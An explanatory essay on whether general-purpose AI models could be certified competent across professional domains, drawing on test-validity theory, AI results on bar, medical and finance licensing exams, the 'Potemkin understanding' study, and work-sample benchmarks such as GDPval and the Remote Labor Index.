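# Whether general-purpose AI models can be certified competent across domains

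## What a certificate of competence would have to claim

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks without rebuilding it for each (the EU's AI Act has its own legal definition). The same model may draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis and check a tax return, and its developer will usually publish test scores for all three kinds of work. Professions have long used tests to vouch for people, through licences and board examinations. Whether a responsible body could do the same for a general-purpose model depends first on what the body would be vouching for.

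Suppose a developer's model has passed a medical licensing exam, a bar exam and an accounting exam, each by a comfortable margin. The developer asks a certification body for a certificate of competence in all three fields.

A domain is a field of work, such as medicine, law or accounting, with its own body of knowledge, typical tasks and standard of adequate performance. Competence in a domain means reliably meeting that standard on the domain's tasks, including tasks that were not in the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what to make of a chess program that can beat the world champion and then lose to an amateur. Its average might look excellent, but nobody could trust it with a particular game. A doctor whose performance varied that much would not be competent. A certificate is a statement by a responsible body that a named system meets a stated standard, for a stated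 scope and period.

The word "system" matters too, because a model cannot take an exam by itself. It needs software, called the harness, to pass it the questions, keep its notes and run any tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. It may also have been given documents. The score belongs to the system, meaning the model together with all of this. If the developer ran the bar exam with a legal database attached and the medical exam with no tools, then two different systems passed. A hospital that runs the same model in its own software has a third system, which has not passed either exam. This problem hardly arises with people, because the person who took the exam is the one who does the job. A developer can also replace a model overnight and keep the product's name. So the certification body would have to name the version, the harness and the tools, and say which changes end the certificate.

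### From a score to a certificate

Specialists in human testing have argued for decades about what people can conclude from a test score. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. By this definition, people can validate only the conclusions they draw from a medical exam's scores, not the exam itself.

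Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned the idea into a procedure that lays out every step and assumption in the reasoning from the score to the decision, then checks the assumptions, especially the weakest. The worked example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This policy assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures algebra, and that the cutoff is in the right place. Kane also identifies assumptions that people usually leave unstated. The remedial course must actually teach algebra, students who pass the test must not stand to gain much from taking the course, and the policy must be better than redesigning the calculus course. The policy can fail if any of these unstated assumptions is false, even though none of them is about the test.

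Kane also complained that people mostly collected whatever evidence was easy to collect. The paper compares this to a pilot who has lost the radio and the compass but reports a strong tailwind. Developers who publish long tables of benchmark results sometimes do the same. Twenty more scores add little if all of them bear on a step that nobody doubted.

For licensing exams, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, use a later version of Kane's scheme with four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and use. A certificate for a general-purpose model may need a fifth inference, from tested domains to untested ones.

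Scoring turns what the system did into a number. It fails if the answer key has an error or the harness misreads which option the system chose. Repeated attempts are a subtler problem. Margolis and colleagues note that letting failed candidates retake an exam inflates the share of unqualified people who pass, and a developer can run an exam as often as it likes. Suppose a system is slightly below the standard and passes three runs in ten by luck. Over five independent runs, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, chance of passing at least once. The certification body therefore needs to know how many runs there were and how the developer picked the one it reported.

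Generalisation is the inference from a candidate's score on these questions to how it would do on all the questions that the examiners might have set. People often make it without noticing. Kane points out that we say John got 60 on the placement test without mentioning the date, the auditorium or the professor who marked it, because we assume that none of them made a difference. For an AI system, we must also assume that the wording of the questions and the order of the options made no difference. The inference also requires that the candidate had not seen the questions. Contamination, meaning the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, invalidates the inference, because a score that comes from recalling these questions does not predict performance on others. The inference can also fail because of coverage. Many exams let strength in one topic make up for weakness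 in another, so a system could pass by answering every cardiology question correctly while recommending dangerous doses for children.

Extrapolation, from exam questions to the work itself, is harder to defend. A written question has already done part of a doctor's job by picking out the relevant findings. Margolis and colleagues say plainly that knowing the right answer on a multiple-choice test does not guarantee doing the right thing in practice, and that patient care also depends on communication, teamwork and whether the patient follows the advice. Still, for human doctors there is real evidence that exams carry over. They cite studies in which:

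- board-certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones;
- heart-attack patients of certified internists and cardiologists had 19 per cent lower mortality;
- internists in the top quarter on their exam had 17 per cent higher odds of giving diabetes care that followed the guidelines, compared with the bottom quarter.

These are correlations, and Kane gave such studies little weight because the outcome measure then needs its own validity argument. Margolis and colleagues still find the accumulated evidence convincing, which seems fair for certification. For licences, though, the best evidence is unavailable, because people who fail never practise and nobody can see how badly they would have done. Boulet (2019), in *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*, adds that doctors work in teams, which makes it hard to attribute a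 patient's outcome to one of them. Boulet is also wary of the easy substitute of showing that one exam agrees with another. Subject scores on one set of osteopathic exams explained 68 per cent of the variance in scores on a licensing exam, but people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and both exams came from the same development process. A developer has similarly weak evidence if it shows that its model's score on a medical exam agrees with its score on a second set of medical questions.

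The certification body probably could not rely on the human studies, because everyone in them had been through medical school and residency, and among such people a high score goes along with many other things. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a human intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read. The test may work well on people and still be a poor guide to the dog's intelligence. A medical exam could instead overrate an AI system, which may score very high through a command of medical text that, in a human candidate, would almost always come with years on the wards. Unlike medical boards, however, evaluators of AI systems can run systems that failed the exam on the same simulated cases as systems that passed, and check whether those with higher exam scores do better. That would be better evidence than any licensing board has for its own exam.

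The next step is to extend the claim across domains. If the body tests three fields and certifies only those, it can skip this step and make three separate arguments. But buyers of a general-purpose model will also want to use it for structural engineering and pension law, where nobody has tested it. Only a general ability that shows up in every domain could justify certifying the model for those fields. The body would have to show that this ability exists, that the exams measure it, and that it is enough on its own in a field with different knowledge and standards. Licensing boards for people never attempt this, and no state admits surgeons to the bar because they did well in surgery.

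The last step is the decision. Even a perfect measurement doesn't settle where the pass mark should be, which depends on how much harm mistakes cause and who bears it. A mark that suits a junior doctor on a supervised ward may be far too low for a system that answers thousands of patients a day unsupervised. The decision also rests on hidden assumptions of the kind Kane found in the placement test. One is that doctors will keep checking the system's work after it is certified.

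### Kinds of validity

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the same tradition to AI evaluation, but they start from the claim instead of the score. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on the questions in a given linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is much stronger evidence that it can handle the textbook than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

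They then separate five kinds of validity, which carry over to the medical case without much trouble.

| Kind | What an evaluator asks | In the medical case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover what the claim covers? | Are psychiatry, paediatrics and emergency care all in it? |
| Criterion | Do scores predict, or agree with, an outcome that people already trust? | Do systems with higher exam scores make fewer errors on real patient records? |
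| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability, and only that? | Is it clinical judgement, or memory for textbook phrasing? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does it survive messy notes and a different hospital? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Do doctors stop checking? |

How much evidence a claim needs for each of the five kinds of validity depends on the claim. When evaluators measure what the claim is about, they need little beyond content and external validity. When they measure one criterion and make a claim about another, criterion validity matters most. When the claim is about a construct, they need construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues divide further. The parts of the test should relate to one another as the theory of the ability predicts, and scores should agree with other measures of the same ability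 but not with measures of something else, such as memorisation.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of expert-written, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as their worked example. GPQA gives reasonable support to the claim that a system can answer questions of this sort, though its choice of topics may leave gaps. For the wider claim that a system can answer scientific questions in general, its scores can be compared with human expert accuracy, but Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence that they predict later performance on any specialised assessment. GPQA gives little support to a claim about general reasoning, because nobody has shown that the questions separate reasoning from specialist knowledge and memory. They also consider using GPQA to support a claim about medical diagnosis. An evaluator would have to get from GPQA to scientific reasoning,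 then to medical reasoning, and then to diagnosis. This requires a tested map of how these abilities relate to each other and to observable performance, which psychologists call a nomological network. For AI systems this map often does not exist, so a system might reason well in physics and badly in psychology without the evaluator having had any warning.

The GPQA ratings rest only on the evidence in GPQA's own paper, and Salaudeen and colleagues call them subjective. The framework shows evaluators where to look for evidence but not how much is enough. Its main point does not depend on any particular rating, however, and a newer model's higher GPQA score does not weaken it, because a higher score on the same questions does not narrow the gap between those questions and the claim.

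Evidence that is weak for a broad claim may be good evidence for a narrower one, so a certification body can certify less than the developer requested instead of refusing outright. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's account to machine-learning benchmarks, includes a step in which the evaluator cuts the inference back to what the evidence supports. How much narrower the claim should be depends partly on the stakes. Salaudeen and colleagues would ask for stringent conditions and independent replication before anyone relies on a system's reasoning in medical triage, and for much less if the system will solve puzzles in a game.

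### What a licensing board vouches for

Margolis and colleagues describe licensing and certification as making modest claims. In the United States, a licence is permission from a government agency to practise an occupation. Certification, in the human professions, is usually a voluntary and more advanced credential from a professional body, such as a specialty board in plastic surgery. The main claim behind both is that a person has met a minimum standard, which protects the public. Licensing boards do not design their exams to predict success on the job or to rank the people who pass. People who say that a model "passed the medical boards" tend to assume that passing the exam makes someone a doctor, and a developer who advertises expert-level performance on the strength of a licensing exam is claiming more than the exam's makers do.

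A licence also has a scope, which can be disputed in court. When Utah's cosmetology board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a licence, the court found that African hair braiding lay outside the public protection that the board existed to provide. At the other extreme, a state's medical licence does not distinguish between specialties. Newly licensed doctors are steered away from brain surgery mostly by specialty boards, employers and insurers, which all ask for further credentials.

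The exam is only part of what a licensing board considers. Boards typically also want education and supervised experience, and the National Board of Chiropractic Examiners adds a minimum age and evidence of a satisfactory background. Once licensed, practitioners face continuing education and sometimes retesting, and state law requires the authorities to discipline those who fall short. The exam can be narrow because supervisors have already watched the candidate handle patients and the board can take the licence away.

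An AI system has the exam result but not the residency or the professional discipline. Anyone who proposes licensing AI systems the way doctors are licensed has to say what would replace these. More testing could replace some of the residency, since a system can work through more simulated cases in a day than a resident sees in a year. Discipline is harder to replace because a system, unlike a doctor, has no career to lose. The certifying body can withdraw the certificate, but the developer and the hospital would bear the consequences, and any fault would be present in every copy of the system.

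In a long-standing dispute over licensing, professional schools often argue that graduating from an accredited programme should be enough to prove competence. Critics answer that schools need tuition income and have their own reasons for keeping students, so an independent body should do the testing. Much the same objection applies to a developer that reports its own model's scores.

### Three claims that sound alike

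The developer's request could mean any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

A certificate could claim competence in one stated use. For example, a system might draft discharge summaries from English-language records of adult patients in one hospital group, with a doctor signing each summary. Evaluators can measure this directly by having doctors grade drafts for a sample of records and comparing the results with what the hospital accepts from its staff. The medical licensing exam is hardly relevant to this claim. The certificate would no longer hold if the system's use drifted, for instance if the hospital started using it for children.

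A certificate could claim competence in a domain, which is roughly what a medical board certifies at the minimum level. That claim would cover tasks that nobody tested. It would have to rest entirely on generalisation and extrapolation from the tested tasks, without the years of training that help support the same claim about a human doctor.

The certificate could also claim competence across domains, which has two readings. The first is competence in each of several named fields, such as medicine, law and accounting. That takes a complete argument and a pass for each field, since an average could hide poor accounting behind excellent legal work. The second reading includes domains that nobody tested, and specialists disagree about how to support it. Salaudeen and colleagues are sympathetic to the view that a score which reliably predicts an outcome is valid for that use, even if nobody can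 say what ability lies behind it. That works well for discharge summaries. Burden thinks it cannot work for general-purpose systems, because the number of test cases needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Evaluators would instead have to measure the underlying capabilities and predict from those. Burden seems right about untested domains, if only because they have no outcome data to correlate scores with. But the certificate would then rest on constructs such as these underlying capabilities, where the evidence for AI systems is weakest.

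So the certification body's first reply to the developer should probably be a question about which of these it is asking for.

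## Professional examinations

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. Newspapers and law professors repeated the figure, and it is probably still the best-known exam result for any AI model.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, high enough to pass in every state that uses it, which is most of them. Illinois Institute of Technology's press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported that the model scored 75 per cent and the average candidate 68. GPT-4's reported percentile is harder to defend, because the exam's makers do not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure seemed to rest on a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the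 exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On a July chart, GPT-4 was around the 68th percentile.

Martínez then used official national data to estimate how first-time candidates score. GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of this group overall and the 42nd on the essays, which make up half the exam. Among those who passed, the people who become lawyers, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in the marking of the essays, so the essay percentiles are uncertain for both groups. GPT-4 still passed, but the same answers put it near the top or slightly below the middle depending on the comparison group. A certification body should therefore check who is in the group before accepting a percentile.

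### Newer results

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In March 2026 Descrybe, a legal software company, tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam. Each model missed between 13 and 23 questions, according to *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026). Descrybe was advertising its own product, so it had no incentive to overstate the other models' scores.

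AI performance on essay exams has improved less clearly. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned grades from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). A year later they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*.

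Researchers have run similar tests in other professions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applied the official pass rule of Korea's medical licensing exam to 46 models. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 980 mock questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, a three-level qualification for investment professionals. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample papers from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) for its certificates in US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance.

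| Exam | Models and date of publication | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar, multiple-choice part | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro (March 2026) | 88.5–93.5% | None of its own; counts for half the total |
| Japanese medical licensing | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok-4 (February 2026) | 95.6–97.2% | 160 points on the essential sections, usually about 220 of 300 on the rest |
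| Korean medical licensing | Gemini 3.0 Pro and four other proprietary models (February 2026) | All passed | 60% overall, 40% in each session |
| CFA Level I | Gemini 3.0 Pro (December 2025) | 97.6% | 70% overall, 60% in each topic |
| CFA Level II | GPT-5 (December 2025) | 94.3% | 60% overall, 50% in each topic |
| CFA Level III | Gemini 3.0 Pro (December 2025) | About 86% | 63% |
| Four IAPP certificates | Gemini 2.5 Pro (August 2025) | 90.0–93.9% | Undisclosed; roughly 66–83% |

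Earlier researchers chose the CFA pass marks. Progress has been fast. In 2023, GPT-3.5 failed the first two CFA levels and GPT-4 passed only the first. Fewer studies directly compare models with people who sat the same paper. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, GPT-5 scored 79.2 per cent on Poland's specialist cardiology exam of spring 2025, while the 153 doctors who took it averaged 72.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant.

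Good results on one exam do not always extend to related exams. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on the licensing exams of 11 Japanese health professions, all from the same ministry. On questions without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 95.5 per cent across the professions. On questions with images, it scored 93.7 per cent for physicians, 68.0 for dentists and 63.5 for occupational therapists. Subjects with less public text may also be harder for models. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), an open model scored only 52 per cent unaided.

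The worst results come from radiology. For the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer of specialist radiology models tested general-purpose models on its own mock version of a British fellowship exam in which candidates report on scans. None passed a single sheet. The developer was comparing competitors with its own product, and it set the pass mark well above the cut-off that human experts produced, so other testers should repeat the exam before anyone relies on the result.

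### From a pass to competence

Applied to these results, the inferences of scoring, generalisation and extrapolation give the certification body four premises to accept, because extrapolation splits into two:

1. The system really earned the score.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. A candidate who can answer such questions can use the same knowledge in practice.
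4. A candidate who passes also has the abilities that the job needs and the exam leaves out.

Examiners can take some aspects of human candidates' competence for granted because of the training behind their scores and because of ordinary abilities, such as noticing that a patient has stopped answering. A model may have only some of these abilities, or none, and its exam score does not help the certifying body find out which it has.

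Errors in the answer key or the marking can make a model's exam score inaccurate. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses answer keys for the MIR, the exam that Spanish doctors sit to get a specialist training post, compiled from two sources that disagreed on 43 questions, 30 of them in the 2017 exam. Where four models agreed on an answer, it matched the 2017 key only 36 per cent of the time, against 85 to 93 per cent in every other year, so the 2017 key was probably wrong. Patel and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, mark the written part of CFA Level III, and they warn that automated markers may favour longer answers.

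The privacy study has more serious problems. Witherspoon and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83 of 90 questions correctly on the privacy technology exam, but its scores on the exam's seven topics add up to 68, or 76 per cent. Whether 76 per cent is a pass depends on the IAPP's secret weighting. They also report a correlation of only 0.24 between models' scores on the management and technology exams, and conclude that managing a privacy programme draws on distinct knowledge. The totals in their appendix give a correlation of about 0.87, or about 0.43 without the weakest model, Llama-3-8B. Ten models are too few to show whether competence in one of these fields goes with competence in another. The best models would probably pass, but a certification body would want to see their individual answers.

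The second premise has stronger support, at least in medicine. Japan published its 2025 medical exam after the training cutoffs of all four models, and Liu and colleagues turned off web search. The models did not score significantly lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2019 one, so contamination probably explains little of their scores.

### Potemkin understanding

Models may differ most from people on the third premise. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, which is why a short exam can test a large subject. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two.

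"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks any relevant example or definition as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct, and people hold only some of the incorrect ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if they hold the correct interpretation. A model that answers a keystone correctly but whose interpretation is wrong elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. An exam designed for people is therefore valid for a model if the model misunderstands concepts only in ways that people do.

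To test this, the researchers used 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The keystone was a definition, on the grounds that a person who can define a haiku clearly has understood it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to:

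- judge whether an example was an instance of the concept;
- produce an example under given constraints;
- edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

The models failed 40 per cent of the producing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They got a little over a quarter of the judging tasks wrong, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme. Lengthening the keystone to require correct answers to several judging questions as well helped only modestly.

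A second experiment tested whether the models' misunderstandings were consistent. Each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate conversation. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Models trained to reason at length were much more consistent, though one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was no better than the other models at editing.

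A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions without understanding them, and that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. It also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and halves all three columns to compensate, although the researchers had doubled only the judging figures. Without a human baseline, the study cannot show that models fail in ways that people don't, which is its main claim. It does show that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept, which is a narrower result but matters for certification.

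It is less clear how far this applies to professional exams, because most of them do not test definitions, and many of their questions require candidates to decide what to do in a given case. In the Japanese medical exam, the four models scored about two to five points lower on clinical questions than on general knowledge, so the gap between knowing and applying was small within the exam format. The models in the Potemkin study are also old by now, and a newer one might do much better. However, some unevenness persisted in mid-2026. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that leading models solved at least 94.7 per cent of a set of problems, but did much worse at judging solutions whose answers could be right even though the reasoning was flawed. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.4 per cent at judging. A person who can solve a problem can usually see that a step is missing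 from someone else's solution, and checking other people's work is a large part of what senior professionals do.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, imagine a medical practice hiring a junior doctor. One candidate, Dr Alex Ivy, has excellent results in the American licensing exam, but nobody would hire Dr Ivy on that alone. In Britain, new doctors have to pass both a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a practical assessment in which they respond to situations that might come up in a clinic.

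One reason for the practical part is that the writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant findings, while a real patient may say only that they feel tired and leave the doctor to decide what to ask next. Xun and colleagues found some evidence of this by running each question that had images both with and without them. For the proprietary models, removing the images lowered scores by an average of 5.7 points on the physician exam, but 39.8 points on the public health nurse exam. On many of the physician questions, the text and answer options evidently gave a model enough information to answer without the images.

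Unlike professionals, candidates answering multiple-choice questions can also assume that they have enough information and that at least one option is right. A contract may refer to an amendment that isn't in the file, and a competent lawyer will ask for it before giving advice. A candidate can get full marks in a multiple-choice exam without ever having to notice that information is missing. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state, so even a perfect score leaves much of what a practising lawyer needs to know untested.

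Declining to act is even harder to test this way. If a blank answer scores the same as a wrong one, guessing is always better. In the Japanese study, Grok-4 at first refused six questions because the images showed faces or genitals. Liu and colleagues told it that these were licensing exam questions and resubmitted them. This was reasonable because the refusals came from a content filter and the researchers wanted to measure knowledge, but the scoring could not have rewarded a refusal even if refusing had been correct. Japan's exam partly addresses this problem by including "taboo" options in about ten questions and failing candidates who choose more than three of them, whatever their total score. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 reached a passing score on an earlier Japanese exam but sometimes chose prohibited options.

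### The exam as a floor

Defenders of exams can give up the larger claim and argue only that a system which passes has at least the minimum knowledge of the field. This is close to how exams work for people. Spain's MIR exam, for example, ranks doctors for specialty training but does not qualify them as specialists. The exam counts for 90 per cent of the final mark and the academic record for 10 per cent, and doctors choose their training posts in rank order.

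Exam scores are good evidence when the buyer needs knowledge from the model and someone else supplies the rest. A 97 per cent score on questions the model had not seen gives real assurance to a medical student who wants a concept explained, or to a doctor who uses the model to look things up and can spot a bad answer. That assurance covers only the topics and the profession in the exam, and performance can vary between topics. In the CFA tests, the best models had their highest error rates in ethics, at around 17 to 21 per cent on Level II. The CFA rule used in the study, which sets a minimum for every topic, therefore suits certification better than a single average.

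Inferring competence from an examination pass fails when people treat a minimum level of knowledge as a minimum level of performance. For a human doctor the two are close, since someone who knows that a drug is dangerous for children will nearly always avoid prescribing it to a child. The Potemkin results are a reason not to assume the same of a model. The missing skills of asking, noticing and declining are a reason to doubt it even if the model applies its knowledge perfectly on paper.

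Exams may be most useful for rejecting systems. In the Korean study, all five proprietary models passed the 2022 paper, but only 9 of the 32 general open models and 1 of the 9 medical ones did. A certification body could run such a test in a few hours and avoid paying for a clinical assessment of a system that fails. Before rejecting a system, it should check that the harness didn't cause the failure, for example by not sending the images to the model.

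### Old models and claims about AI in general

Many academic studies of exam performance test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated named language models on applied tasks, about a third of them in medicine. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran their tests.

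The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by about four points a year, and GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models the researchers had tested, and such claims became more common each year.

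The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Depending on that assumption, the median gap ranges from about 4 to 15 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, it was 3.52 points. The gap was positive in every version. The audit does not show that any particular finding would change with a newer model, because nobody reran the tests. Nor did it find that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones.

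If a paper's abstract reports that AI fails a pharmacy exam but the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, the paper is poor evidence against a current system. A paper reporting that AI passes is equally poor evidence for a system the researchers did not test. A certificate applies to a particular system, and almost no published paper describes one fully enough for a certification body to know what it would be certifying. Gringras and Salahshoor were able to check whether 3,052 papers reported every relevant setting, such as the reasoning mode and the tools, and only 36 did. None of the 84 law papers did.

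Even careful studies can be out of date when they are published. Liu and colleagues tested what were then the four strongest public models in August 2025. By the time they published in February 2026, Google had replaced the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 3 Pro. An exam can be rerun quickly on the new version, but a certifying body that also wanted evidence from months of supervised work would find it much harder to keep up.

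## Samples of professional work graded by experts

Employers often test job applicants by asking for a piece of work, and since 2025 several research groups have tested AI systems in much the same way. They collect assignments that professionals have already completed and give a system the same brief and files. Experts then compare the result with the professional's version or mark it against a rubric, which is a list of requirements.

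Work samples are harder to score than exams, but they require less extrapolation to the job because they use tasks that people have already done for a living. A valuation workbook, for example, has no answer key, and two accountants may disagree about whether it is good enough. Each task also takes an expert hours to write and more hours to mark, so there are few of them.

### Three sets of real assignments

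*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that most of the work is digital. People recruited from those occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, turned their own past work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled human and AI deliverables, taking over an hour for each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, partly because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

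OpenAI has since built a successor for internal use, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. A certification body could not tell from that gain whether either model is good enough to certify.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, tests AI on jobs that freelancers had already completed. The team paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, along with its brief and files. The jobs include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority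 whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The team first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, uses almost no human graders. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned each one into a task on a virtual computer, with a script that compares the system's output with a hidden reference. Most scripts first check a condition the work must meet to score at all. For example, a program for a cutting machine gets zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is. Reviewers reject any task that could be marked only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

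| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tasks | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork | More than 250 experts |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work | 55 fields |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | 240 | About 1,500, of which 122 are in the current public set |
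| Grader | Experts in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators per project | Scripts, with a few narrow AI checks |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's version | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client | Full marks |
| Best result | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% (November 2026) |

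The GDPval figure is more than a year old, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly, from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent. Some of that rise comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 a project. For the newer models, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the work before the system hands it in.

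### What counts as a pass

Two equally good professionals who did the same GDPval task would each win about half the time, so a system at 47.6 per cent is close to the experts it is compared with. Remote Labor Index scores can't be read this way, because the evaluators also ask whether a client would accept the work. A second freelancer with only the brief and the files would presumably fail some of these projects too. A certification body would need to know how many before it could say whether 15 or 40 per cent is far below professional standard.

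A licence also doesn't require work better than an experienced professional's, since work that loses that comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had another group of experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in about 23 per cent of cases the second group preferred the model's version. About 29 per cent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A licensing board would care more about that 3 per cent than about the win rate.

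Professionals who use a model also have to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the job when the result isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the job takes a person, and w is the model's win rate. The review took 109 minutes on average and the job took 404. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, 11 per cent less than working alone. At GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5 per cent, the professional would have been quicker working alone.

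Newer models win more often, which lowers the last term of the estimate, but the 109 minutes remain as long as somebody has to check the work. A certificate would therefore be worth most to a buyer who stopped checking because of it. That buyer would need evidence about the worst deliverables, which a win rate does not provide. The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out.

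### Which model does better work?

Reports in November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent, or about 99 and 50 of the 240 projects. That month OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. A buyer would probably choose Fable 5.2 after seeing only the first comparison and GPT-6.2 Astra after seeing only the second.

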